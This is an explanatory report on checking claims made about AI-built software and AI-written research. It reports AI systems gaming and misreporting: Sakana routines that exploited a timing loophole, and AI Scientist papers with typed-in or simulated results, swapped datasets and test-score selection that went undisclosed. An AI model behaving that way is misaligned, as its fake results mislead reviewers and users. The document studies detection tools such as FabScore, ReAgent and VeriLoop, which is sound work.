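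Users on X soon found otherwise. One reported a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI blamed a subtle mistake in Sakana's code. The evaluation had a loophole that let some routines score well without doing the required work. In a correction reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana acknowledged the loophole, apologised, said it had closed many like it and promised a revised paper.

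Searching for the fastest code makes any loophole in the timing more harmful. Suppose 1,000 candidate routines include five that are really twice as fast and one that appears 100 times faster because it skips the work. The search would rank the faulty routine first. A figure introduced by "as high as" comes from the top of such a list, where measurement errors are concentrated.

Arithmetic can sometimes rule out a claimed speedup before anyone reruns the code. If a routine must read 2 gigabytes of data and the processor can read at most 2 terabytes per second, the routine needs at least a millisecond. If PyTorch takes three milliseconds, no correct replacement can be more than three times faster. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revised benchmark for AI-written graphics code, includes stronger tests and a guideline for judging whether performance claims make sense.

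Kowatek's report also overstates the claim. The quoted figure is for individual operations, but the report describes training whole AI models up to 100 times faster. If one operation takes a tenth of the training time, making it 100 times faster reduces the total time to 90.1% of the original, so training speeds up by only about 11%.

### Cursor's browser

On 14 January 2026 Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, published Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post about running hundreds of agents on one project. Lin wrote that the agents had spent close to a week "building a web browser from scratch" and had produced over a million lines of code. The post linked to the code and showed the browser on screen. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works", and his post drew over 6 million views, according to Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of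 AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026).

Two days later, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the published code failed to compile, with 34 errors. embedding-shapes went back through 100 commits (saved versions of the code) and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor had not said which version produced the screenshots. In a forum thread started by embedding-shape, commenters discussed a developer who got the browser running after two hours of fixing errors, though some pages took a minute to load.

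The 100 failures are good evidence about the code Cursor had released, but weaker evidence for embedding-shapes' suggestion that the browser had never compiled. The project had nearly 30,000 commits, and at their peak the agents made about 1,000 an hour, so 100 consecutive commits could have taken as little as six minutes. A random sample of 100 commits from the whole history would have been much more informative.

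Lin, posting as wilsonzlin on the programmers' forum Hacker News, replied that he had merged a newer version that fixed the build, and that the system can "occasionally" leave the code incomplete. He later wrote in *Towards self-driving codebases* that requiring every commit to be correct had nearly halted the agents' work, so Cursor tolerated a small, steady rate of errors. He described the code as "perhaps rarely completely clean", which fits the 100 failures better than "occasionally" does. He concluded that such a project needs a separate "green" branch, where an agent repairs a snapshot before release.

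Simon Willison, an independent developer, defended the project in a discussion posted by lumpa. He said the agents had been compiling the code throughout, and that people had misread failures in the project's public automated checks. The agents may have been compiling their own copies, but embedding-shapes had compiled the public versions as well as looking at those checks.

By 19 January Cursor had added build instructions. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) reports that he followed them on a Mac and got a working window. Google's home page was legible, though a huge plus sign floated near the search button, and his own blog looked mostly right. He took the obvious glitches as a sign that the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

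"From scratch" was harder to defend. Truell had listed the parts of the engine that the agents built, and nindalf, a Hacker News commenter, compared his list with the libraries named in the project's files. Lin's replies and his interview in Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, fill in most of the rest:

| Part on Truell's list | What the project used |
|---|---|
| HTML parsing, which reads a page's structure | A parser from Servo, an existing browser engine |
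| CSS cascade, which works out how each element should look | The agents' code, with Servo's libraries for reading the style rules |
| Layout | The agents' code for ordinary text, blocks and tables; an existing library, Taffy, for two newer kinds of layout |
| Text shaping, which picks and places letter forms | An existing library, HarfBuzz |
| Paint | The agents' code, with existing graphics libraries |
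| A custom engine for JavaScript, the language of interactive pages | Unfinished and switched off; an existing engine, QuickJS, was included as a stopgap |

The agents wrote much of the layout and styling code, so Nindalf's description of the browser as Servo "with extra steps" is unfair. But Truell's description was wrong about the parser, and the custom JavaScript engine wasn't yet running any JavaScript. Lin says an agent had turned the engine off while others were still building it. He attributes the borrowed libraries to an oversight in the instructions. In a later run, the agents were told which libraries they must not use.

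Embedding-shapes then built another browser with a single agent in three days. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it displays web pages with 20,000 lines of Rust and no outside Rust libraries, though it relies on the operating system for images and text. He puts Cursor's project at about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many. The two browsers have different features, so this is only a loose replication, but it suggests that line count is a poor measure of how much of a browser the agents had built.

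### Anthropic's C compiler

In February 2026, Carlini reported in Anthropic's announcement, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. A compiler translates a program's text into instructions for a processor. This one could build a bootable copy of the Linux 6.9 operating system for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

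The post also lists what the compiler could not do. Its output was slower than that of GCC, the standard free compiler, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Some projects didn't build, and some steps still needed GCC:

- **Boot code for x86 processors.** Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode on these machines and allows 32 kilobytes for that code. Claude's version took over 60, so GCC compiled this part.
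- **Assembling and linking.** An assembler turns the compiler's output into machine code, and a linker joins the pieces into one program. Claude's versions were still buggy, so the demonstration video used GCC's.

Carlini also used GCC during development. All 16 agents kept getting stuck on the same bug when compiling Linux, so he compiled most of the files with GCC and a random few with Claude's compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to involve those few files. The agents had no internet access, but they had a correct compiler to compare against, which a team building a new kind of program would not have.

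Within hours, someone reported that the example in the compiler's instructions, a program that prints a greeting, failed on a fresh installation of Fedora or Ubuntu because the compiler looked for two standard files in the wrong place. The failure is weak evidence of how well the compiler translates C, but it shows why a rerun should start from a clean machine, where files left over from development can't hide a missing step.

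*CCC vs GCC* (2026), which recounts that episode, also describes a much larger test on two matching virtual machines. Claude's compiler compiled all 2,844 C files in a build of Linux 6.9 without an error, but the linker then reported some 40,000 undefined references and produced no working system. The post says that Anthropic's claim "needs a footnote". The test result also needs qualifying, because the test did not rerun the setup in Carlini's video. Carlini's demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker, while the tester used GCC only for the boot code and for files already written in assembly language.

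The same tester compiled the database program SQLite. It gave correct answers, but a benchmark that took 10.3 seconds when compiled with GCC without optimisation took over two hours, or 737 times as long. Almost all of that time was spent on one of the 42 operations, which looks for values in one table that are missing from another and took 7,432 seconds instead of 0.047. Without that operation, the slowdown would have been roughly 10 to 20 times.

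The post attributes the slowdown to inefficient use of memory, which it estimates makes each step about four times slower, and to the program's larger size, which it estimates slows it by another factor of two or three. It says that this compounds over a billion steps. But a constant slowdown doesn't compound, because if every step takes 12 times as long, so does the whole job. The GCC version also couldn't have done a billion steps in 0.047 seconds, since that would be 21 billion a second. The two copies of SQLite therefore probably did different amounts of work. One possible cause is a compiler bug that made SQLite choose a very inefficient method but still get the right answer, which checking only the answers would miss.

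Outsiders got different results for the speed of the compiler itself. *CCC vs GCC* found that it took about a third longer than unoptimised GCC to compile SQLite. *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) found that it took about a third less time on a generated file of 500 small functions. The tests used different programs and machines, so both results can be right.

That second evaluation found correct results across a wide range of C features. It also included six deliberately broken programs, and Claude's compiler accepted four without a warning, including one that stores the word "hello" in a variable meant for a whole number. A test suite of valid programs can't reveal this weakness.

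### Eleven bugs and 400,000 random programs

The most thorough check came from the compiler researcher John Regehr, whose group wrote Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that generate random C programs. Another user had already tested Claude's compiler with both. The compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs without reporting an error, a far higher failure rate than its 99% pass rate on standard test suites would suggest.

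Regehr (2026) describes how he then tested and repaired it:

1. YARPGen generates a program and predicts the number it should print.
2. If the compiled program prints something else, another tool shrinks it to a few lines that still fail.
3. OpenAI's coding agent Codex fixes the bug and adds a test for it.
4. The random testing resumes.

Most of the bugs involved confusing signed whole numbers, which can be negative, with unsigned ones. One of the shrunken programs divides 3,357,492,005 by 3, which gives 1,119,164,001 after dropping the remainder. The largest signed 32-bit number is 2,147,483,647, so a compiler that treats 3,357,492,005 as signed gets −937,475,291 instead, and the result of the division is negative.

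After 11 fixes, about 200,000 YARPGen programs and another 200,000 from Csmith revealed no further errors. Zero failures in 200,000 random tests gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 67,000 programs from that generator would fail. The result doesn't cover the parts of C that the generators never use, where Regehr is sure that more bugs remain. It also applies only to his repaired copy, not to the compiler that Anthropic released.

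Regehr had thought it quite possible that the compiler was so specialised for its original tests that nobody could repair it. Eleven fixes are good evidence against that. He didn't try to understand the repaired code, so he can't say whether the fixes are good in any deeper sense.

### What makes a rerun informative

The three announcements held up to different degrees:

| | Sakana | Cursor | Anthropic |
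|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Routines up to 10–100 times faster | A browser built "from scratch" that "kind of works" | A compiler that can build Linux 6.9 |
| Evidence released | Paper and code | Code and screen recordings; build instructions came later | Code, test results, costs and a list of limits |
| Outsiders' test | Reran the code; one user found it three times slower | Compiled it: 34 errors at first, a working window after repairs | Built Linux and SQLite; ran random programs |
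| Claim the evidence supports | Some routines were bogus, and the speedups need remeasuring | The repaired version shows some real pages, with JavaScript off and several borrowed parts | It compiles most C correctly but has basic bugs, and the Linux demonstration needed GCC |

A report of a rerun, like a verdict on a proof file, has to name the version tested. Truell said the browser had over 3 million lines and Lin said over 1 million, and both may have been right when they counted. Carlini said Claude would keep changing the compiler in the days after release. Embedding-shapes handled this well by linking to the list of commits tested.

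Build instructions should include every command and setting. Willison built Cursor's program with only a handful of commands once Cursor had published them. Carlini's post doesn't give the commands used for the Linux video, so *CCC vs GCC* had to use its own split of the work between the two compilers.

To check a speed claim, outsiders need the same input and either the same hardware or a stated tolerance. "Faster than GCC" is too vague to refute, but a rerun could refute "Compiles SQLite 3.46.0 in 80 to 95 seconds on this machine, in at least 18 of 20 runs." The producer should choose the range before the rerun, since a range chosen afterwards can be made to fit almost any result.

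The check for correct output should be separate from the timing, and preferably written by someone else. If the same script does both, one loophole can make a wrong routine look both right and fast. Fresh inputs also make it harder for code to pass by returning a stored answer. Even when the answers are right, the timing is worth checking again, as the SQLite query shows.

The list of dependencies should include the tools used to build the program as well as its libraries. Cursor's libraries were listed in a public file that took minutes to read, though finding out what each one did took longer. A list of the compiler's libraries would not have included GCC's part in the Linux demonstration, which outsiders knew about because Carlini disclosed it.

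As with the Jacobian formula, even a perfect rerun can't show how much people helped the AI. Lin says that nobody intervened during the week-long run that produced the browser, but he had revised the instructions between earlier runs.

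## lean-zip: a compression library with a proof of correctness

Regehr's random tests showed that bugs in his repaired C compiler were rare, but they couldn't show that none were left. A proof about a program can cover every input. In early 2026 Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude rewrite zlib, a C library that many programs use to compress data, in Lean. Claude also proved that when the new version, lean-zip, decompresses data it has compressed, the result is always the original data.

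*When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), a post on Leonardo de Moura's website, calls the human guidance "minimal" but doesn't describe the prompts. Claude had no special tools or training for theorem proving. The work had four steps:

1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core.
2. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests.
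3. Claude proved theorems about the code, and Lean checked the proofs.
4. Work began on a faster version, with a proof that it behaves the same way. This was unfinished in February.

### One theorem for every input

The main theorem is that for every sequence of bytes d shorter than 2³⁰ bytes (one gibibyte) and every compression level ℓ,

decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = d.

Claude proved similar theorems for raw DEFLATE and for gzip, a related format.

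Tests could never establish this, because there are more than 10²⁴⁰ different inputs of just 100 bytes. A proof deals with them all by general reasoning. Take a much simpler compressor that replaces each run of a letter with the letter and a count, so that "aaab" becomes "a3b1". To decompress, one writes out each letter the stated number of times. This always restores the text, for two reasons:

- Empty text compresses to nothing, and nothing decompresses to empty text.
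- Suppose some text s comes back correctly, and put a letter x in front of it. If s begins with x, the compressor adds 1 to the first count. If not, it adds "x1" at the front. Either way, decompression gives one x followed by s.

Any text can be built this way from an empty one, one letter at a time, so the result holds for all texts. DEFLATE needs a far longer proof because it replaces repeated passages with references to earlier copies and gives common symbols shorter codes.

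The size limit comes from Claude's proof, not from compression itself. The proof used a fixed allowance of computing steps, which data below the limit never uses up. By June, Lean's slides included a more general theorem, in which the user chooses the maximum size.

### A compressor that copies its input

A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem but save no space. De Moura argues in his post that a proof "cannot be gamed", but this is true only of the property stated in the theorem. If a compressor and decompressor were based on the same misreading of the zlib standard, the decompressor could still recover the original data, but no other program could read the compressed files.

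The tests are evidence that lean-zip follows the standard, but the post overstates the result when it says they confirm that the two libraries behave equivalently. As with SWE-bench, code that passes every test can still differ in ways no test covers. There may be stronger evidence, since *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) lists lean-zip among projects that prove code correct against a written specification. A formal description of DEFLATE would rule out the copier, but someone would still have to check that description against the published standard.

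A theorem about compressed size must be stated carefully, because no lossless compressor can shrink every input. There are 2ⁿ sequences of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so if every sequence got shorter, two would compress to the same output and the decompressor couldn't restore both. One could still prove that the output is never more than 1% longer than a large input, or that a million zeros compress to under 2,000 bytes. How well the library compresses ordinary files has to be measured.

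| Property | Does the copier have it? | Evidence for lean-zip |
|---|---|---|
| Restores the original data | Yes | A theorem |
| Follows the standard format | No | zlib's tests, and apparently a proof about DEFLATE |
| Makes ordinary files smaller | No | No theorem in the announcement and no figures in the README |
| Runs fast | Yes | A benchmark program, but no results in the README |

Users also need to call the verified functions. The README of Morrison's public repository, kim-em's *lean-zip*, describes the package as "bindings", meaning code that lets Lean programs call the C library. Its examples call Zlib.compress and Zlib.decompress, but the theorem is about ZlibEncode.compress and ZlibDecode.decompressSingle. Anyone who copies the examples therefore appears to get the old C code, which the theorem doesn't cover.

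### 105 million attempts to break it

In April, Kiran Gopinathan, who later traced the false Collatz disproof to a kernel bug, had a Claude agent attack lean-zip. He describes the experiment in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He first removed the theorems and documentation because the agent might give up if it learned that the code came with proofs. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and checking for crashes.

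After 105,823,818 runs over about 19 hours, the agent had found no memory errors in the code with proofs, but it had found two flaws elsewhere. A 156-byte ZIP archive could trigger either one.

The more serious flaw was in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that compiled Lean programs use. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. A ZIP archive records the size of each file inside it, and the malicious archive gives this size as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. Arithmetic on 64-bit numbers wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so adding 24 gives 23. The runtime therefore reserves only 23 bytes, reads in more data than that, and overwrites whatever comes next in memory. Attackers can sometimes use such an error to take over a program.

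This flaw was in the theorem's trusted base. The theorem is about Lean definitions, and it applies to a running program only if the compiler and runtime execute them correctly. A runtime bug can make the program behave differently from what the theorem describes, but the theorem remains true, whereas a kernel bug would cast doubt on the theorem itself.

The other flaw was in lean-zip's own archive reader. If an archive listed a file's size as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the reader tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The ordinary unzip program avoids this by comparing the listed size with the size of the archive. Nobody had proved anything about the archive reader, so this flaw was neither in the proved code nor in the trusted base.

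Lean's developers responded with a new release on 14 April. According to Lean's note for version 4.29.1 (2026), the faulty code now reports that it is out of memory. The developers also added checks elsewhere in the runtime so any similar overflow will cause a crash instead of corrupting memory.

The proof did not fail, although the title of Gopinathan's post suggests that it did. De Moura also overstated the result in his March slides when he wrote that the AI "proved that the code is correct", since much of the package had no proof.

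The fuzzers found no memory errors in the proved code mainly because ordinary Lean code can't read past the end of an array. The theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, whereas attackers send files that no normal compressor would make. A Lean rewrite with no theorems would probably have done about as well on this test. C lacks Lean's protection, and *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, the website of the original zlib, lists several recent fixes for memory errors. One of the errors could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer, and Claude Opus 5.5 found another.

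A dispute over cryptographic software concerned the same distinction between a library and its proved parts. In February, Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company known for formal verification. Symbolic Software says Cryspen replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Even if that is right, people who use a library also run its unverified code.

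### VeriBench: choosing what to prove

Getting the original data back is an obvious thing to prove about a compressor. For most programs, someone first has to work out which theorems would be worth having. Miranda, Daruru and colleagues (2026), in *VeriBench*, tested whether AI can do this. Their benchmark has 884 tasks, ranging from sorting a list to security code and medical devices. For each one, the AI receives a Python program and must write a Lean version, with tests, theorems and proofs. The main results cover 176 reference files that people had edited from AI drafts:

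| System | Files that type-check | Stated theorems proved | Estimated match with the reference theorems (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 100% | 24% | 0.102 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 100% | 11% | 0.098 |
| Sonnet 4.6, one attempt without feedback | 31% | 28% | 0.105 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 4% | 0.156 |
| Leanstral v2 | 29% | 7% | 0.058 |

A file type-checks if Lean accepts it as well formed, even if every proof in it is just the placeholder "sorry". Even a complete proof may show little about the code. For a function that adds two whole numbers, a file could prove only that the function returns 3 when given 1 and 2.

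Gemini had the highest match score, 0.156, but it ran on a different set of tasks, and Lean rejected most of its files. The two agents whose files all type-checked scored about 0.10. Another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each file's theorems with the reference ones and rated the match from 0 to 10, so 0.10 means an average rating of 1, not that a tenth of the theorems were right.

Nobody has compared that judge directly with people. Miranda and colleagues did compare a different AI judge, based on GPT-5.3-Codex, with ratings from five people. The correlation was 0.61 for the ratings, but only about 0.38 for the rankings of the answers. The ICML conference version of their paper gives a correlation of 0.70. In the fuller version, what seems to be the same figure comes from an archived result that can't be fully rerun because the original scoring files are missing.

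Even a high correlation wouldn't show that 0.10 is the right level. A judge that gave every answer half the human rating would correlate perfectly with people but be too harsh. The reference theorems aren't a perfect standard either, since only about 57% of them have complete proofs, and an AI that proved a different useful fact could get a low rating. The results are good evidence that these agents rarely chose the same theorems as the benchmark's curators, but weaker evidence that their theorems were bad. Newer models may do better.

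### Proofs about code already in use

Neither lean-zip nor VeriBench proves anything about the original program. Most people still run zlib in C, and an AI's translation into Lean may subtly change what a program does. *AutoSpec* (2026) avoids this by translating Rust programs into Lean mechanically with Aeneas, a tool that also helped to verify con-ron. Microsoft does the same for SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, and proves theorems about the Rust code its engineers wrote.

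C code is harder to work with, but *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes proofs about parts of liblzma, an existing compression library. AI agents wrote the proofs, the proof assistant Rocq checked them, and people controlled the specifications. Verifying one decoding function took 1,595 agent sessions. The work also exposed a case where the C standard doesn't define the program's behavior.

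If a program already has a Lean version, AI can speed that version up without changing its behaviour. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, agents wrote 92 replacements for code from 17 translated projects. All 92 were faster in small benchmarks and came with a proof that they matched the Lean code they replaced. But only tests connect the Lean translations to the original programs, so a translation error could carry over into the faster version.

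### Cost, users and suitable programs

Formal proof used to take too much work for almost all software. The team behind seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the code, according to the ImperialViolet blog post *We have proof automation now* (2026). The blog's author, inspired by lean-zip, wrote a decompressor for the newer Zstandard format in Lean. AI models proved four properties of one of its routines in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The models had to change the routine to prove them, and the decompressor is ten times slower than the standard one. The author didn't publish the code, so nobody else can check the proofs.

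Larger projects still take weeks. Lean's June slides describe a 39,000-line proof about the safety checker of Move, a language for financial contracts. The proof took 27 working days with Claude's help, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. People still had to supply the new proof strategies.

Amazon uses Lean to verify a privacy tool in its Clean Rooms service and Cedar, which decides who may access what. Google is developing proofs for risky Rust code, and a joint project with Signal aims to verify its messaging protocol. People wrote much of this software, so these projects are better evidence that companies value proofs than that they trust programs written entirely by AI.

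Proofs suit programs whose purpose is easy to state exactly. A slow but obviously correct program can serve as the specification for a fast one. De Moura, for example, wrote a three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a tree, and an AI wrote 70 lines containing a more efficient version and a proof that the two always give the same result. Even simple specifications can leave gaps. If the only requirement for a sorting program is that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

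A program that leaves every message unencrypted satisfies the theorem that decrypting an encrypted message gives back the original, and it is more dangerous than a compressor that only copies its input. Secrecy needs a separate theorem. So does running time, because a program that takes longer for some keys than for others can leak the keys.

Databases are harder to specify than compression, but one can at least state that a crash during a write must not corrupt the data. For a web browser, one could prove that the layout code follows a particular written rule, but it is hard to think of a theorem that means "this page looks right".

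## Research papers written by AI agents, checked against their code and logs

A paper's claim that a method succeeds 85.5% of the time depends on a particular run with particular data, and a proof about a program can't show that the run took place. AI agents now carry out such runs and also write the papers, so the main evidence for a result is often files that the same agent produced.

### From an idea to a number in a table

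Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, divide the work of most automated research systems into four stages:

1. A person describes a task, and the system proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it.
2. The system writes code and runs experiments. It often tries many versions and uses an internal score to choose which to keep.
3. It writes a paper about the results it kept.
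4. An AI reviewer assesses the paper.

In the second or third stage, an agent can introduce a number that does not come from the run it is supposed to report. An agent that can't find a dataset may generate a substitute, and one that can't implement a measurement may type in a plausible value. It may also copy a number from the wrong run when it writes the paper.

*FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author. That paper reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%, defined as the share of attempts that reached a goal within a step limit. But its evaluation script generated the rate by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85 instead of counting attempts. Rerunning the script would give roughly the same rate, so a rerun alone would seem to confirm the result.

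### What FabScore found

FabScore, the method that exposed this case, uses a coding agent to list every numerical result and figure in a paper as a separate claim and compare the paper's description of each with the code. If the comparison is inconclusive, the agent runs the code. It then gives each claim one of six verdicts: verified, one of three kinds of fabrication (of data, experiment or result), or one of two kinds of unverifiable (no relevant code, or too little evidence).

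Chen and colleagues count an experiment as fabricated if the paper describes a different method from the one in the code, or reports different results from those the code produces. This is broader than the everyday meaning because it doesn't require intent to deceive. Of the fabricated experiments, 44.6% used simulated or typed-in values in place of part of the experiment, but another 24.0% had a wrong formula, which could be an honest mistake.

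They applied FabScore to 144 papers that came with code:

| Source | Papers | Claims | Claims fabricated | Claims unverifiable | Papers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 1,271 | 13.9% | 3.6% | 43% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 530 | 50.9% | 7.4% | 50% |
| Agents4Science, accepted (2025) | 27 | 2,438 | 11.7% | 68.5% | 59% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (2025) | 27 | 1,387 | 53.6% | 16.5% | 81% |
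| FARS (2026) | 30 | 1,352 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 10% |
| All | 144 | 6,978 | 21.2% | 28.8% | 48% |

The accepted conference papers look much better than the rejected ones, but FabScore couldn't settle more than two thirds of their claims. Of the claims it did settle, 37% of those in accepted papers and 64% of those in rejected papers were fabricated, compared with 30% across all sources.

The overall rate of 21.2% also depends on how many papers Chen and colleagues took from each source. It is a poor guide to the newest systems, since FARS, the most recent, had almost no fabricated claims. Its makers also checked their papers more carefully than most. *FARS* (2026) says they recruited human experts to review the papers and audited each one against its source files, because automated reviewers aren't designed to detect invented results.

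When FabScore reports a fabrication, it is almost always right. Six AI researchers checked the 144 fabrications it reported in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142. They didn't look for fabrications it had missed, but it probably missed many. A version that used OpenAI's Codex instead of Anthropic's Claude Code raised more false alarms on the same 30 papers, but people confirmed 270 of its findings. Unless the two agents divided the papers into claims differently, Claude Code missed at least 128 fabrications. The 21.2% figure comes from Claude Code, so it is probably too low.

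### Reviewers who see only the text

Agents4Science also used AI reviewers. Chen and colleagues compared their reviews with FabScore's findings and concluded that the reviewers had flagged 142 of the 1,027 fabricated claims (13.8%). The reviewers caught about half of the fabricated data but a tenth of the fabricated experiments. Most of the reviews that caught a fabrication had noticed a contradiction within the paper, and only 4% had noticed a mismatch between the paper and its code.

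Suppose reviewers with this record assess 1,000 claims, of which 212 are fabricated. They would catch 29 and miss about 183. If they accept every sound claim, they accept 971 claims in total, of which about 183 (18.8%) are fabricated. That share is higher if they also reject some sound claims.

This calculation combines two samples, since the 21.2% covers all five sources and the 86.2% covers only the conference papers. Among the conference papers alone, 26.8% of claims were fabricated, and at least 24% of accepted claims would be fabricated. Real reviewers also accept or reject whole papers rather than individual claims, so these percentages are best read as the chance that a claim is fabricated when no reviewer has objected to it.

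AI reviewers do much better when the error is in the text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. He didn't count false alarms, so a system could have scored well partly by flagging many things that weren't errors.

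Human reviewers are no better at this. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had inserted. Careless reading was therefore probably not the main problem at Agents4Science, since a result that was typed in rather than computed can look normal on the page. Adding AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests if they tend to make the same mistakes. The same survey cites a panel of nine AI judges that was worth about two independent votes.

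### What the logs reveal

Luo and colleagues tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of AI Scientist. They invented a task about patterns of coloured shapes, so that neither system could have learned the answers in training, and flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. When 20% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect method should score only about 80%.

AI Scientist reported scores of 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth. It got these scores by using a small sample of the data it was given or making up a new dataset, not by looking at the test data. Its papers didn't always mention the change. Agent Laboratory made the same kind of change in two runs without disclosing it.

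A second experiment looked for selective reporting. Each system chose from five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on every measure. The researchers then reversed only the test scores, so the candidate with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. A sound procedure would choose as before, since test data are meant for a final check, not for choosing between methods. AI Scientist never chose that candidate before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

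Choosing which method to report by its test score inflates results even if every number is genuine. If 20 methods are each right 80% of the time and are tested on 1,000 questions, luck will typically move each score by about 1.3 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 82.4%. A paper that reports only this method will seem to show a 2.4-point improvement, and nothing in it will look wrong, but the logs will contain the other 19 results.

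Code can also reveal data leakage, in which test data get into the training data. Neither system did this on its own, so Luo and colleagues edited some projects to include it. They then asked an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for four kinds of fault, using 200 projects for each kind, half of which had the fault. The model was right 51.4% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74.0% of the time when also given the logs and code.

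The model is still too unreliable to use alone. It caught 78% of the faults but also flagged about 30% of the sound projects. If one project in five had a fault, about 60% of the flagged projects would be sound. Newer models would probably do better.

Outsiders often can't get the logs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 automated research systems. Of these, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released records of their runs or the random seeds, the starting numbers needed to repeat a program's random choices.

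### ReAgent: turning a claim into something to run

ReAgent, which Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond the Text*, checks a paper in two parts. It reads the code first and then runs it:

1. It turns each claim into a "contract" that lists the method, dataset, settings, measure and reported value, and where they appear in the paper.
2. It searches the code for the part that should carry out each item. It starts with the instructions and main scripts, then reads the relevant functions.
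3. It looks for conflicts that are visible without running anything, such as a missing method, a typed-in result or leaked test data.
4. For each claim that needs a run, it writes a target that specifies the required files, the expected output and the evidence to collect.
5. A second agent runs the experiment. It may repair a file path or a software setting, but it may not change the method.
6. ReAgent records the outcome as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced, and keeps the commands and logs.

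The "blocked" category is useful when a claim can't be fully checked. One project reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent got 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model contained a web page, so ReAgent could run only the last part of the experiment. Calling the result a mismatch would have treated a broken file as evidence against the claim.

Shen and colleagues tested ReAgent on projects from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve on the best published results in AI. Of its 188 projects, 92 lacked a report, code, data or a trained model. The researchers audited the other 96 by hand, using AI to help find possible problems, and found 28 projects whose code conflicted with their claims.

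ReAgent's scores imply that it caught 23 of the 28 and wrongly flagged 16 of the other 68. It was therefore right about the code in 78% of projects, modestly better than the 71% it would have scored by approving everything. Codex, using the same underlying model, was right in 42%. ReAgent was more accurate in judging whether a run supported the reported result, at 91%. It got both parts right for 71% of the projects, compared with 35% for Codex. Shen and colleagues give no cost per audit, but rerunning experiments requires paying for computing power.

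In eight of the 33 projects whose reported numbers people or agents could reproduce, the code didn't do what the report described. One report, for example, credited an improvement to one statistical technique, but the code used another. Someone who only reran these eight projects would have accepted them all. ReAgent caught seven of them by reading the code.

### VeriLoop: fixed checks before a model's opinion

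Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoop*, start with checks that need no AI model. These are ordinary programs that apply fixed rules:

- **Numbers.** Every figure with at least three decimal places must appear in the logs, allowing for rounding and percentages. A minus sign must not turn into a plus, and a figure that the report attributes to a particular log must be in that log.
- **Code.** The program looks for typed-in results, random data that replaces a missing file, and choices based on test scores.
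- **Claims.** The system registers each claim's wording and blocks any change made after the latest evidence came in.

An AI model with read-only access then examines the same files, using a list of possible faults. It does not see the first agent's summary, which might lead it to conclude that nothing is wrong. Under strict blocking, a project passes only if neither the fixed checks nor the model finds a problem.

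The test set has 16 projects, nine sound and seven defective. Yang and colleagues created five of the seven defects by editing sound projects. They recorded a hash of every file so that all the checkers saw the same version.

| Checker | Defective projects blocked | Sound projects let through ("clean yield") |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks for numbers and code | 5 of 7 (71.4%) | 7 of 9 (77.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet | 6 of 7 | 9 of 9 |
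| Codex | 7 of 7 (100%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Fixed checks and Codex, strict blocking | 7 of 7 (100%) | 7 of 9 (77.8%) |

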